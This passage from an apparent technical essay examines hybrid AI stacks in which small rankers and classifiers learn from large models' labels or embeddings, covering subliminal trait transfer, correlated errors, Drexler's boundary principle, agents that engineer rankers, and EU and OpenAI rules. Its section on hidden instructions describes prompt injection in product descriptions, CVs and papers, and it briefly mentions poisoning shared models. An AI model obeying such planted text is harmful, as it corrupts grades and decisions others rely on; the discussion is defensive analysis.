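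The requirement for a shared base model has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines transfer between versions of a small model with different random seeds, and finds that the strength of the teacher's preference explained 12 to 44 percent of the variation in how well traits passed between them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

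Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for a small classifier whose design differs from the teacher's, such as a BERT model trained on Gemini's labels. The classifier doesn't share the teacher's internal directions, and it can only output scores for its own task. This is an inference, since these follow-ups studied language models as students. LinkedIn's 8B judge is a language model, but it had a different base from o3 and LinkedIn's engineers trained all its weights, so the conditions that favor subliminal learning were absent. A company that trains one copy of a model on another copy's output has more reason to check for it. A classifier of any design can still learn the visible errors in its labels, such as a penalty for dialect.

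### Many products with the same blind spots

If many companies build on the same upstream model, their products may fail the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) warns that shared algorithms can make hiring or lending decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how far failures coincide with the ratio

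H = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if failures were independent

Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly reject the same 1 percent. If both wrongly reject the same 4 percent instead, H, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected one, is 4. Each lender's own error rate is still 10 percent, so neither could detect this overlap by testing only its own system.

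Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though average error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. When classifiers were trained to detect earrings and necklaces in photos of celebrities, failures coincided more among those trained from scratch than among those built on the foundation model CLIP. The researchers suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch learned quirks of the photo collection, while CLIP's broader training made the others less sensitive to them.

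Among systems that shared a foundation model, linear heads on a frozen encoder had more failures in common than fine-tuned encoders did, for both images and text. Freezing the encoder saves work but may preserve more of its weaknesses.

Choosing different upstream models reduces the overlap in errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that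 both got wrong, though no public information links them.

This also weakens tests that use one language model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A judge from another company is therefore only partly independent of a student's teacher.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank 60 résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews. With each firm using a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75 percent. Some of these applicants were probably poor matches for the job,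 so the figures don't measure unfair rejections alone.

Shared rankings also benefited applicants in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found jobs got closer to their first choice when all firms used the same model, because the favored applicants could choose among many offers. Sending more applications also mattered less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

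These experiments used language models directly, not small classifiers trained on their labels. The classifiers' errors might be more varied because companies use their own data and guidelines. An attacker who poisoned a shared model's training data or distributed an altered encoder could also affect every product built on it.

### Repairing the source

A shared source also has the advantage that its owner can find and repair a fault once for everyone. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that this can work. The team, from the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to be less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning. The encoders' average score on a newer version of the robustness index, where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their average performance on 63 diagnostic and related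 tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

The improvement was especially clear in Phikon-v2. Before the repair, software sorted its embeddings of lymph node images into groups that partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterward, the groups largely matched the presence of cancer and hardly reflected the hospital. None of the five hospitals in this test had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the repair also worked on images from new hospitals.

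However, the repair was incomplete, and the older encoder Phikon reached only 0.63. Averages can also hide individual failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measures robustness image by image and finds that every image-patch encoder it evaluated still has some cases in which the hospital or another technical factor outweighs the biology.

Repairing the large model does not automatically fix existing products. Each company still has to recompute its stored embeddings and train new heads if the repaired model is an encoder, or generate new labels and retrain the student if it is a teacher.

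## Offline, stored or live: where the general model runs

A company is most likely to catch a large model's mistakes if it can check the output before it affects users. Whether this is possible depends on when the model runs.

| Placement | What the large model receives | What it can produce | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training only | A sample of past items | Labels, examples, formulas or code | The service keeps running but slowly becomes outdated |
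| Scheduled batch | Every item in an input file | An entry in a table for each item | Old entries keep working, but items added since the last run have none |
| Nearline | Each new or changed item | A vector or features, soon afterward | Old items keep working, but new ones lack entries almost at once |
| Live | The user's request, often with their history and the candidates | A score or vector used immediately | The service fails or falls back on a simpler method |

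A system can use several of these placements at once. A retriever, for example, needs both stored item vectors and a live query encoder.

LinkedIn's search uses all four. The 8B judge grades examples before training. A smaller language model shortens job descriptions and profiles in advance, and LinkedIn stores the results. An encoder compresses each item into a few vectors nearline, and another small language model ranks the candidates live. Borisyuk and colleagues report that in people search, the stored summaries cut the longest prompts from about 1,500 tokens to 500 without a measurable loss of quality.

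### Batch jobs as bounded services

Suppose a shop wants to use a language model to sort a million products into 20 categories. Its engineers write one request per product, containing the description and the list of categories, and submit the requests in batches. The inputs are fixed, the job has a deadline, and the model assigns each product one category independently of the others.

The shop can then inspect the results before using them. Software can reject any answer outside the 20 categories, compare a sample with a gold set, and look for sudden changes since the last run. If something is wrong, the old table stays in use. This arrangement is close to a bounded service in Drexler's sense.

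OpenAI's *Batch API* and Anthropic's *Batch processing*, the documentation for two current batch interfaces, give these terms:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests per batch | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest batch | 200 MB | 256 MB |
| Time limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Results available for | 30 days by default | 29 days |
| Price compared with live requests | Half | Half |

For Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for tasks such as classification, Anthropic charges $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens in a batch. If each of the shop's requests had 500 tokens and each answer had 10, the million products would need at least ten batches and cost

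500 × $0.05 + 10 × $0.25 = $27.50

Some of the limits come from the interface itself. Anthropic processes each request independently, and customers can't modify a batch after submitting it.

Other limits are up to the customer. Anthropic's batches accept tools such as web search and code execution, and the model can take more steps in a batch than in a live request because no connection has to stay open. Some models can write up to 300,000 tokens in one answer. If the shop gave the model a tool that reads and writes a shared database, information could pass from one product to the next despite the separate requests. A batch job is therefore a bounded service only if the engineers leave out the tools and reject any answer that isn't in the expected format.

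### Drexler's boundary principle

Drexler argued that people can limit an AI system without understanding how it works inside, by controlling what crosses its boundaries. Information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs, except for the limited amount the system can infer. For example, a system could not work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any language. Restrictions at one boundary also limit later parts of the system, because "a component cannot transfer information that it does not have".

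Information theory has a precise version of this principle. Let K be what the large model knows, T the table it fills, and S the small model trained on that table. If the table is the only route from K to S, then

I(K; S) ≤ I(K; T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The small model can't learn more about the large model's knowledge than the table contains.

Restricting a general-purpose model's output matters more than restricting its inputs. Its training data covered much of the public web, so it may recognize brands from their descriptions even when a shop leaves the brand names out of its requests. Label tables and embedding tables differ greatly in how much information they pass on.

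A grade with five possible values carries at most about 2.3 bits (log2 5), so a million grades fit into about 0.3 MB. An embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes up 24,576 bits, so a million embeddings need about 3 GB, more than 10,000 times as much.

The large model may be able to write software, but a student model could hardly learn that from product grades. People can also compare a sample of the grades with the products. However, limiting how much information crosses the boundary doesn't make that information correct. A consistent prejudice, such as the penalty for dialect that Törnberg found, fits easily into 0.3 MB.

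Nobody can read an embedding table in the same way. Drexler suggests training another model to extract a particular kind of information from the vectors. The information is there if that model succeeds and probably absent if it fails, provided that nothing is deliberately hiding it. But this test finds only what someone thinks to look for. Pathology encoders recorded which hospital an image came from, although nobody intended them to, and a team that tested only for cancer types would have missed it.

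Drexler also expected that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource would not develop the same ability itself. Meta's experts, which rely on the foundation model for knowledge of users' long-term interests, fit this description. Engineers can see where that knowledge enters, but the experts would presumably do much worse without it.

### Instructions hidden in the data

The boundary principle does not protect against harmful information already in the input. A seller could write in a product description that any AI system should give the product the highest grade. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a similar case in which a job applicant's CV contains hidden instructions for the screening system to approve it.

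Such attacks, known as prompt injection, work because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls this kind of system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. Defenses include detecting suspicious text, marking which parts are data, and training models to prioritize real instructions. According to the NCSC, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't inherently make. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), instructions inserted into papers clearly shifted the scores from most of the tested models, though a few seemed unaffected.

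A fixed output format limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. A labeler without tools can't send anyone the company's data, but a format check would still accept the highest grade, because it is a valid answer. If many sellers used the same sentence, a student trained on the labels might learn to associate that sentence with high grades. Fixing the labeler alone wouldn't correct the student.

Random checks would probably miss a rare attack. If 1 in 10,000 descriptions contained the sentence, a sample of 300 would have about a 3 percent chance of including one. Searching all the descriptions for text addressed to an AI system would work better, as would relabeling suspicious items with that text removed.

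### Feedback loops

When a company runs a batch job repeatedly, earlier outputs can affect later ones, even if the job itself keeps no memory between runs. Suppose a shop relabels its products every night and includes each product's recent click count in the request. The labels affect the ranking, the ranking affects which products shoppers see and click, and the clicks affect the next night's labels.

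If the labeler underrates handmade goods by 2 points each time, and 80 percent of the previous night's error carries over through the clicks, the error on night t is

e_t = 0.8 e_(t−1) + 2

The error grows until it settles at 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points, five times what a single run would produce. Checking one night's labels against that night's inputs could miss most of this error, because the clicks would seem to justify the low grades. The shop could break the loop by leaving click counts out of the requests, or measure the problem by showing some products at random.

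LinkedIn's 8B judge could create a different feedback loop. Borisyuk and colleagues report that LinkedIn uses the judge to train and evaluate the ranker and to help decide which new versions to launch. A version that has learned the judge's errors could therefore be more likely to launch. The main outside checks are members' behavior and the experts' gold set.

Meta's foundation model learns continuously from users' reactions. According to Li and colleagues, new interactions reach the training system after about 30 minutes on average. To update the live model within minutes, Meta sends only part of the weights at a time, such as 30 percent. This keeps recommendations current but leaves much less time for inspection than a nightly table. Drexler noted that separate memory lets engineers decouple performing a task from learning from it, but continuous training gives up much of that separation.

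### Large models in the request path

Meta's foundation model also runs live, and LinkedIn's ranker is a pruned language model. Both companies use a large or originally general-purpose model in the part of the system that the usual hybrid design keeps small.

LinkedIn made this affordable by storing as much as possible in advance. In a newer design called MixLM, the ranker takes the text of the query together with the few stored vectors for each item. Borisyuk and colleagues compare it with two rankers that take only text:

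| Ranker in job search | NDCG@10 | Items scored per second on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.943 | 290 |
| Stored summaries, pruned model | 0.922 | 2,200 |
| MixLM | 0.924 | 22,000 |

LinkedIn also saves the final scores and can reuse them because the same model gives the same score for the same searcher, query and result. More than half of scoring requests use a saved score. At busy times, the system reduces the average number of candidates it scores from 250 to 130.

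A live model can have less freedom than an offline one. LinkedIn's software runs the ranker once over the text, takes its scores for "yes" and "no", and skips the steps that would generate words. The ranker started as a language model, but in this setup it can't write a sentence or use a tool, so its output is narrower than that of an offline batch job with web search. Because the ranker runs live, LinkedIn can't inspect each answer before a member sees the results.

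### Agents that engineer small models

Language models have also begun to do the engineering work on small models. In a campaign at Meta, described by Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, an agent worked on the ranker that suggests searches when someone taps the search bar but hasn't typed anything. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated these steps:

1. Claude looks for ideas in Meta's code and in published research, then chooses seven changes to the ranker.
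2. Seven parallel calls to Claude write the code, one for each change.
3. Meta's systems train the seven candidates, along with a comparison run that shows how much results vary by chance.
4. The software keeps a change if it reduces the error by at least 0.0005 compared with that run.
5. It records the results, including a list of ideas that didn't work, for use in later rounds.

The error combines the normalized entropy for predicting clicks with that for predicting what users do afterward:

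L = 0.3 × NE_click + 0.7 × NE_afterward

In 31 days, the agent completed 1,097 candidate experiments and kept 325 of the changes, using about 360,000 GPU-hours. The error fell from 0.6611 to 0.6388. Several of the changes were designs that Meta's team had never tried. The agent found its best model well before the 31 days ended.

The agent scored every candidate on the same test examples, so some of the 325 changes may have scored better by luck. A live test, which is better evidence, showed a 0.23 percent increase in the number of searches, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points.

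The new ranker also made the suggestions appear more slowly. Users could notice the delay, but the agent had no reason to avoid it because Meta's objective didn't include speed. Drexler argued that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task makes it narrower and safer, because unneeded abilities use up resources. But his argument depends on the objective penalizing resource use and side effects, including delays like this one.

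Drexler also argued that designing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, as long as time and computing resources are limited. The Meta campaign mostly fits this description. Engineers set the objective, steered the search, reviewed the final model and ran the live test, and the ranker now runs without Claude. Code is a much broader output than a label, but engineers can read it, and the system saved each accepted change separately.

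Choosing the objective was a large part of the engineers' contribution. An earlier version of the agent optimized only for click prediction, which rewarded it for getting easy cases right. Its improvements didn't reliably carry over to live use.

Other agents have longer memories or more authority. Meta (2026) describes one that can work on ad-ranking models for weeks, shutting down while they train and resuming where it left off. Engineers approve its computing budget in advance. With its help, three engineers proposed improvements for eight models, which used to take two engineers per model.

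*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at YouTube, based on Google's Gemini, that can change what the ranker is optimized for. The agent analyzes user logs and rewrites the code that defines the ranker's training label. One new definition, which added a signal of whether users were actively engaged, raised the main metric for the part of YouTube where it was tested by 0.17 percent. A second agent chooses which candidate changes to test on live users, and the results go into a shared record that guides later proposals. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final measurements.

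This feedback loop is deliberate, and its safety depends heavily on the chosen metrics. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a ranker can improve on a poorly defined reward while making users less satisfied. *CORAL* (2026) similarly describes an agent that adjusts a live recommendation system and learns from the measured effects of its earlier decisions. The agents in *AutoLR* (2026) have less authority. They do everything from research to preparing a candidate for launch, but engineers decide which candidates enter live tests and which reach all users.

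## Narrow service or general model at work

At YouTube, an agent based on Gemini can write the code that defines a ranker's training label, and the ranker then runs without Gemini. People could call this ranker a narrow service because it only orders videos, or the work of a general model because Gemini shaped what it learned. Much of the disagreement over hybrid stacks is likewise between people answering different questions, one about what a system does and the other about what shaped it. The narrow-service view comes from Drexler's 2019 report, and the main objection to it is based on the foundation models that appeared soon afterward.

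### Drexler's case for judging the service

Drexler recommends judging an AI system by the service it delivers rather than by how it works inside. Software engineers already treat services this way. A program that calls a payment service only has to know what to send and what comes back, so the payment company can rewrite everything in between. By this standard, Target's decision trees and LinkedIn's pruned language model provide the same kind of service, because both score a set of candidates for a query. Services also routinely rely on narrower services, so a head that needs an encoder can still be a service.

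This view works well for checking daily results, but it leaves out differences that appear only when something changes. Two classifiers could give identical answers for months even though one runs on its own and the other sends every item to a hosted encoder. If the provider shut down the encoder, only the first would still work.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve those problems brilliantly. This separation is normal in AI because each released version of a system can be fixed software. The production version of Walmart's small ranker could score products without further learning.

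Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. LinkedIn's ranker lacks this ability, but the process that produced it comes closer, because the engineers could write guidelines for a different task, have a general-purpose model grade examples, and train another small model on the grades. Much of the generality in such a company is therefore in its process for making models rather than in the models it serves to users.

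Drexler's argument that optimization narrows a system starts from physical engineering. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Likewise, an efficient translation system won't plan a car's route, because route planning would use computation without improving any translation. A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose engineers choose the model that maximizes

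J = Q − cR

where Q is the model's quality at its task, R is the computation it uses, and c is the price they put on computation. If removing a layer lowers Q by 0.001 and saves computation worth 0.005, they gain by removing it, whatever else the layer could do. LinkedIn's engineers made this kind of trade when they cut eight layers from their ranker.

The formula doesn't remove abilities that rely on the same parts of the model as the task. The layers that help a ranker interpret "entry level data analyst" may also help it interpret a news story. The formula also gives little reason to narrow the upstream model, whose developers want it to be good at as many tasks as possible.

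Drexler allows that a narrow service may need broad knowledge. A good translator has to know something about sports, chemistry and human motives, but the task is still bounded: turning text in one language into text in another. A 2016 Google system handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations in the system whatever their language, so it had learned something about meaning as well as how to match words. The training examples and the objective defined the task implicitly, so nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

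Relevance ranking is like translation in this respect. LinkedIn's ranker benefits from information about how a mail handler's work differs from an administrative assistant's, but it uses that information only to produce a score. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

The translation example fits a general-purpose labeler such as o3 less well. Google trained its translator only to translate, whereas o3 can grade a job match, write a program or plan a trip. When o3 grades job matches, it is kept to that task by its instructions and the surrounding software, not by its training.

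### How foundation models changed the argument

Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, when developers often trained a separate model for each task. It describes a future in which translation, aircraft design and computer security would probably run on "substantially distinct computational systems". OpenAI announced GPT-2 in early 2019, and within a few years a single model could provide many of these services.

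Critics of Drexler's picture argue that the costs of training made this change likely. Suppose training a model from scratch costs S for each task, building one shared foundation model costs F, and adapting it to a task costs a. For N tasks, sharing is cheaper when

F + N a < N S

which means that

N > F / (S − a)

Suppose a shared model costs $50 million, adapting it to each task costs $10,000, and a separate model for each task costs $1 million. Sharing becomes cheaper at 51 tasks. Few companies have that many tasks, but a provider's customers together have far more.

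Companies can save money by distilling or compressing a general model after adapting it, because the full model does more computation per request than most tasks need. How much they can shrink it depends on the task. A translation model probably needs much less general ability than a model that runs a company.

Critics therefore expect specialized systems to derive from the same few foundation models and share some of the same faults, much as linear heads on one frozen encoder tend to make errors on the same people. They also expect development to concentrate in a few firms, because only a few can afford the largest training runs and customers have little reason to buy a much weaker model.

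Hybrid stacks only partly support the prediction about concentration. LinkedIn used o3, a leading model at the time, to apply its written guidelines, and weaker general models did poorly at Meituan. But Netflix and Zalando still use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. An encoder can remain useful for years after better models appear, especially if a company can download the weights and keep the stored vectors. The market for labelers may therefore be more concentrated than the market for encoders.

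Defenders of Drexler reply that concentration is compatible with the services view. One company could develop many services and still keep their tasks separate. They add that a model with broad abilities can have narrow responsibilities. An office assistant may know a lot about law and history, but the job may consist of processing invoices. Sharing one well-tested model might even be safer than having every organization train its own.

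The two sides also disagree about whether thousands of running copies of a model are many AI systems or one. The copies have the same weights and get the same upgrades, which makes them more uniform than the services in Drexler's report. But different instructions can make them behave differently, and copies that answer separate requests don't necessarily coordinate. Coordination matters a great deal if the worry is a single system with its own plans, but less for a hybrid stack, because two copies can penalize the same dialect without exchanging information.

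Drexler's later writing still treats specialization as the norm. In June 2025, Drexler wrote in the newsletter *AI Prospects* that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". The guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists Drexler's idea that coordinated small models could outcompete large ones on narrow tasks. LinkedIn's use of o3 fits the remark about generalists, since the company gave a model with very broad abilities the single job of grading search results.

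But a model's role is easier to change than its abilities. LinkedIn's engineers could use o3 for a different task the same day by giving it a new prompt and access to a database. Walmart's engineers couldn't do this with their small ranker, because its network can only output a relevance score.

### Four separate questions

To call a hybrid "narrow" or "general" is to answer up to four questions at once, and each has its own test.

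**Capability: what can the deployed model do?** Engineers can examine which outputs it can produce and try it on other tasks.

Training records partly show where a specialized model's knowledge came from. Removing or replacing an input shows how much that input adds.

**Dependence: what does it need to keep running?** The simplest test is to switch off the upstream model in a copy of the service.

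**Control: who can change its behavior?** This includes anyone who can alter the weights, replace an upstream model or withdraw access to it.

The table applies the questions to four systems from earlier sections.

| System | Capability | Origin | Dependence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart's ranker, trained on a large model's labels | Scores a query and a product | General text, search logs, and human grades passed on by the teacher | Its own weights | Walmart |
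| FineWeb-Edu's linear head on a frozen encoder | Turns an embedding into one score | The encoder's training and Llama's grades | The same encoder for every new page | Whoever runs the head and encoder |
| Meta's expert | Predicts reactions in one part of Meta's apps | Mostly Meta's behavior logs | Fresh embeddings from the foundation model | Meta, through either model |
| LinkedIn's pruned language model | Scores a search result, and perhaps more | General text, o3's grades and members' behavior | Its own weights and some stored summaries | LinkedIn |

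Walmart's ranker is a narrow model that runs independently, but much of what it learned came from larger training efforts. It can keep working if its teacher model disappears, but fixes to the teacher don't carry over to it.

Whether FineWeb-Edu's classifier is narrow or general in capability depends on whether the encoder counts as part of the system. The head performs only one task, but the same embeddings could support many others, and anyone with labeled examples can train another head in minutes. Suppose a page's embedding were just (0.6, 0.8). A head for educational value with weights (1, 0) would give it a score of 0.6, while a spam filter with weights (−1, 1) would give it 0.2.

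The encoder can help sort pages on subjects as varied as chemistry, football and tax law, but it can't write a page or carry out a task without another model. That makes it much more general than Walmart's ranker and much less general than o3.

Of the systems in the table, Meta's expert depends most on its upstream model. That model is larger than the expert, but both are specialized rather than general-purpose.

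Control over the expert is also less direct than it looks. If x stands for the expert's own features and z for the user-item pair, its prediction has the form

p = g(x, f(z))

where g is the expert and f is the foundation model. An update to f can change the prediction even if nobody touches g. A record of changes to the expert alone would miss this. Both models belong to Meta, so the company can at least investigate both. A customer of a hosted encoder can examine only the head.

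LinkedIn's pruned model is the hardest to classify by capability. In service it can only rank, but its weights came from a language model, and further training doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned before. The ranking scores can't show whether it kept other abilities because they measure only the one the engineers tried to keep.

Engineers could test whether the model still has general abilities by restoring its ordinary text output and giving it other tasks. If it failed, they could train it briefly on one of those tasks and compare it with an untrained network of the same size. Much faster learning would suggest that general knowledge remained in the weights. This is mostly a theoretical concern for a ranker that stays on LinkedIn's servers. It would matter more if someone stole or published the weights, because LinkedIn's software would no longer limit how the model was used.

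General knowledge and dependence on a large model therefore don't always go together. Meta's expert needs a large model for every request but draws little on general text, while LinkedIn's ranker started with general knowledge and no longer needs the models that trained it. Dependence is the relevant measure for someone worried about a provider shutting down. Capability matters more for someone worried about unexpected abilities, and by that measure all four deployed systems look narrow, though there is some doubt about what LinkedIn's weights still contain.

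### How European rules classify the parts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

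For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount of computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission gives several examples of unnamed models. One with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23, above it, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A language model as small as LinkedIn's unpruned student can therefore exceed the threshold. By this formula, Snowflake's encoder, with 109 million parameters, would need about 153 trillion tokens to reach it, roughly ten times the size of FineWeb.

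A model that outputs only vectors fails the second part of the test, however much computation went into it. The Commission gives language special weight because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually general and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission also excludes models that pass the test but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 operations.

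None of the Commission's examples is an encoder. CLIP arguably performs many tasks, since companies use its vectors for search, artwork selection and recommendations, but it could also be seen as performing only one, encoding, while other components do the rest. The emphasis on generating content favors the second reading, so a vector-only model probably falls outside the rules, though the exception could allow a different decision.

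The answer may differ for an encoder made from a language model. Alibaba built its Qwen3 Embedding models by training its Qwen3 language models further. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, not as a new model. Qwen3 Embedding could therefore count as a stage of Qwen3, even though an identical encoder built from scratch would probably be outside the rules.

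A different company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the computation that went into the original model. Suppose a company turned the 600-million-parameter model into a ranker by training it once on 8 million pairs of 1,500 tokens each. That would take

6 × 600 million × 12 billion ≈ 4.3 × 10^19 operations

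The limit would be about 4.3 × 10^22, a thousand times as much. Ordinary fine-tuning for a ranker is unlikely to come close, and the finished ranker might also qualify for the exception for narrow models.

Meta's foundation model would probably fall outside the definition too, since it predicts what users will do and doesn't generate language. Keeping it in-house alone wouldn't exempt it, because the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for a process essential to a service for others.

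The Commission pays less attention to where a model's knowledge came from. For the ordinary threshold, only computation that directly updates the model's own weights counts. Stricter rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which are presumed to pose "systemic risk". For that threshold, developers must also count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded examples, and the computation used to train any existing weights they reuse. A student model's total therefore includes the computation used to train its teacher if the student starts from the teacher's weights, but not if it learns only from the teacher's outputs.

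### Training a classifier on OpenAI's output

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products. But they allow customers to train models meant mainly to "categorize, classify, or organize data", such as embeddings and classifiers, as long as the customers do not distribute these models or make them commercially available to third parties.

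This exemption covers much of the training that a hybrid stack requires. A shop can train a relevance classifier on a GPT model's grades and use the classifier in its own search. It could also train an encoder for its own use, even though OpenAI sells embedding models. Showing shoppers the ranked products presumably doesn't count as distributing the model. But if a startup sold the same classifier to other shops, the exemption wouldn't apply, and the startup would have to determine whether its classifier competes with OpenAI's products.

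The small model's purpose also matters. Bing trained a small language model to write page summaries like GPT-4's. A company bound by the 2023 terms couldn't rely on the exemption for such a model, because the model's main purpose is to generate text. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Component | General-purpose under the EU guidelines? | Covered by OpenAI's 2023 exemption? |
|---|---|---|
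| Large language model that supplies labels | Yes | No |
| Encoder that outputs only vectors | Probably not | Yes, if the customer keeps it |
| Small classifier trained on labels | No | Yes, if the customer keeps it |
| Language model fine-tuned into a ranker | Probably not, if it can only rank | Probably, if the customer keeps it |
| Small language model that writes summaries | Depends on its training and abilities | No |

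A May 2025 OpenAI services agreement keeps the ban on competing models "except for a Permitted Exception", which is probably the same exemption under a shorter name. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add no separate rule about training on outputs. A company should still check its own contract before labeling millions of items, because large customers may negotiate different terms and other providers may not offer the same exemption.

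Under the 2025 agreement, the customer owns the output as between the two parties, so a company that has stored its labels can keep using them within the agreed limits. It does not own the model that produced them. OpenAI may update its services, and if an update removes important functions, the customer's remedy is to end the agreement. OpenAI can also suspend access in a security emergency, without notice if necessary. Like a shutdown, a suspension would hurt a search service that uses a hosted encoder far more than a company that only needs labels.
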